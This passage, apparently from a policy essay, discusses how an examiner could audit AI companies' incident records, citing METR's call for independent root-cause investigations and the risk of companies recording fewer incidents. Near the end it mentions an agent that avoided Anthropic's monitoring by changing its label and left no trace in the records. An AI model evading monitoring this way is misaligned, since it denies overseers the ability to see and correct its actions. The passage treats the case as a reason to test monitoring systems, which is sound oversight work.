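Reading records takes much less work than investigating every incident, and it reveals less about how a company trains its models. The examiner could publish the number and type of unreported incidents while keeping technical details confidential. The most serious cases would need a full investigation. METR has called for companies to keep systematic records of incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

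Companies might respond by recording fewer incidents. A law could set a minimum for what they must record, and the examiner could compare the records of similar companies, as Casper and colleagues want courts to do with safety documents.

Sampling incident records also can't reveal an incident that nobody noticed. An agent that avoided Anthropic's monitoring by changing its label might have left nothing in those records, so the examiner would sometimes need to test the monitoring system as well.
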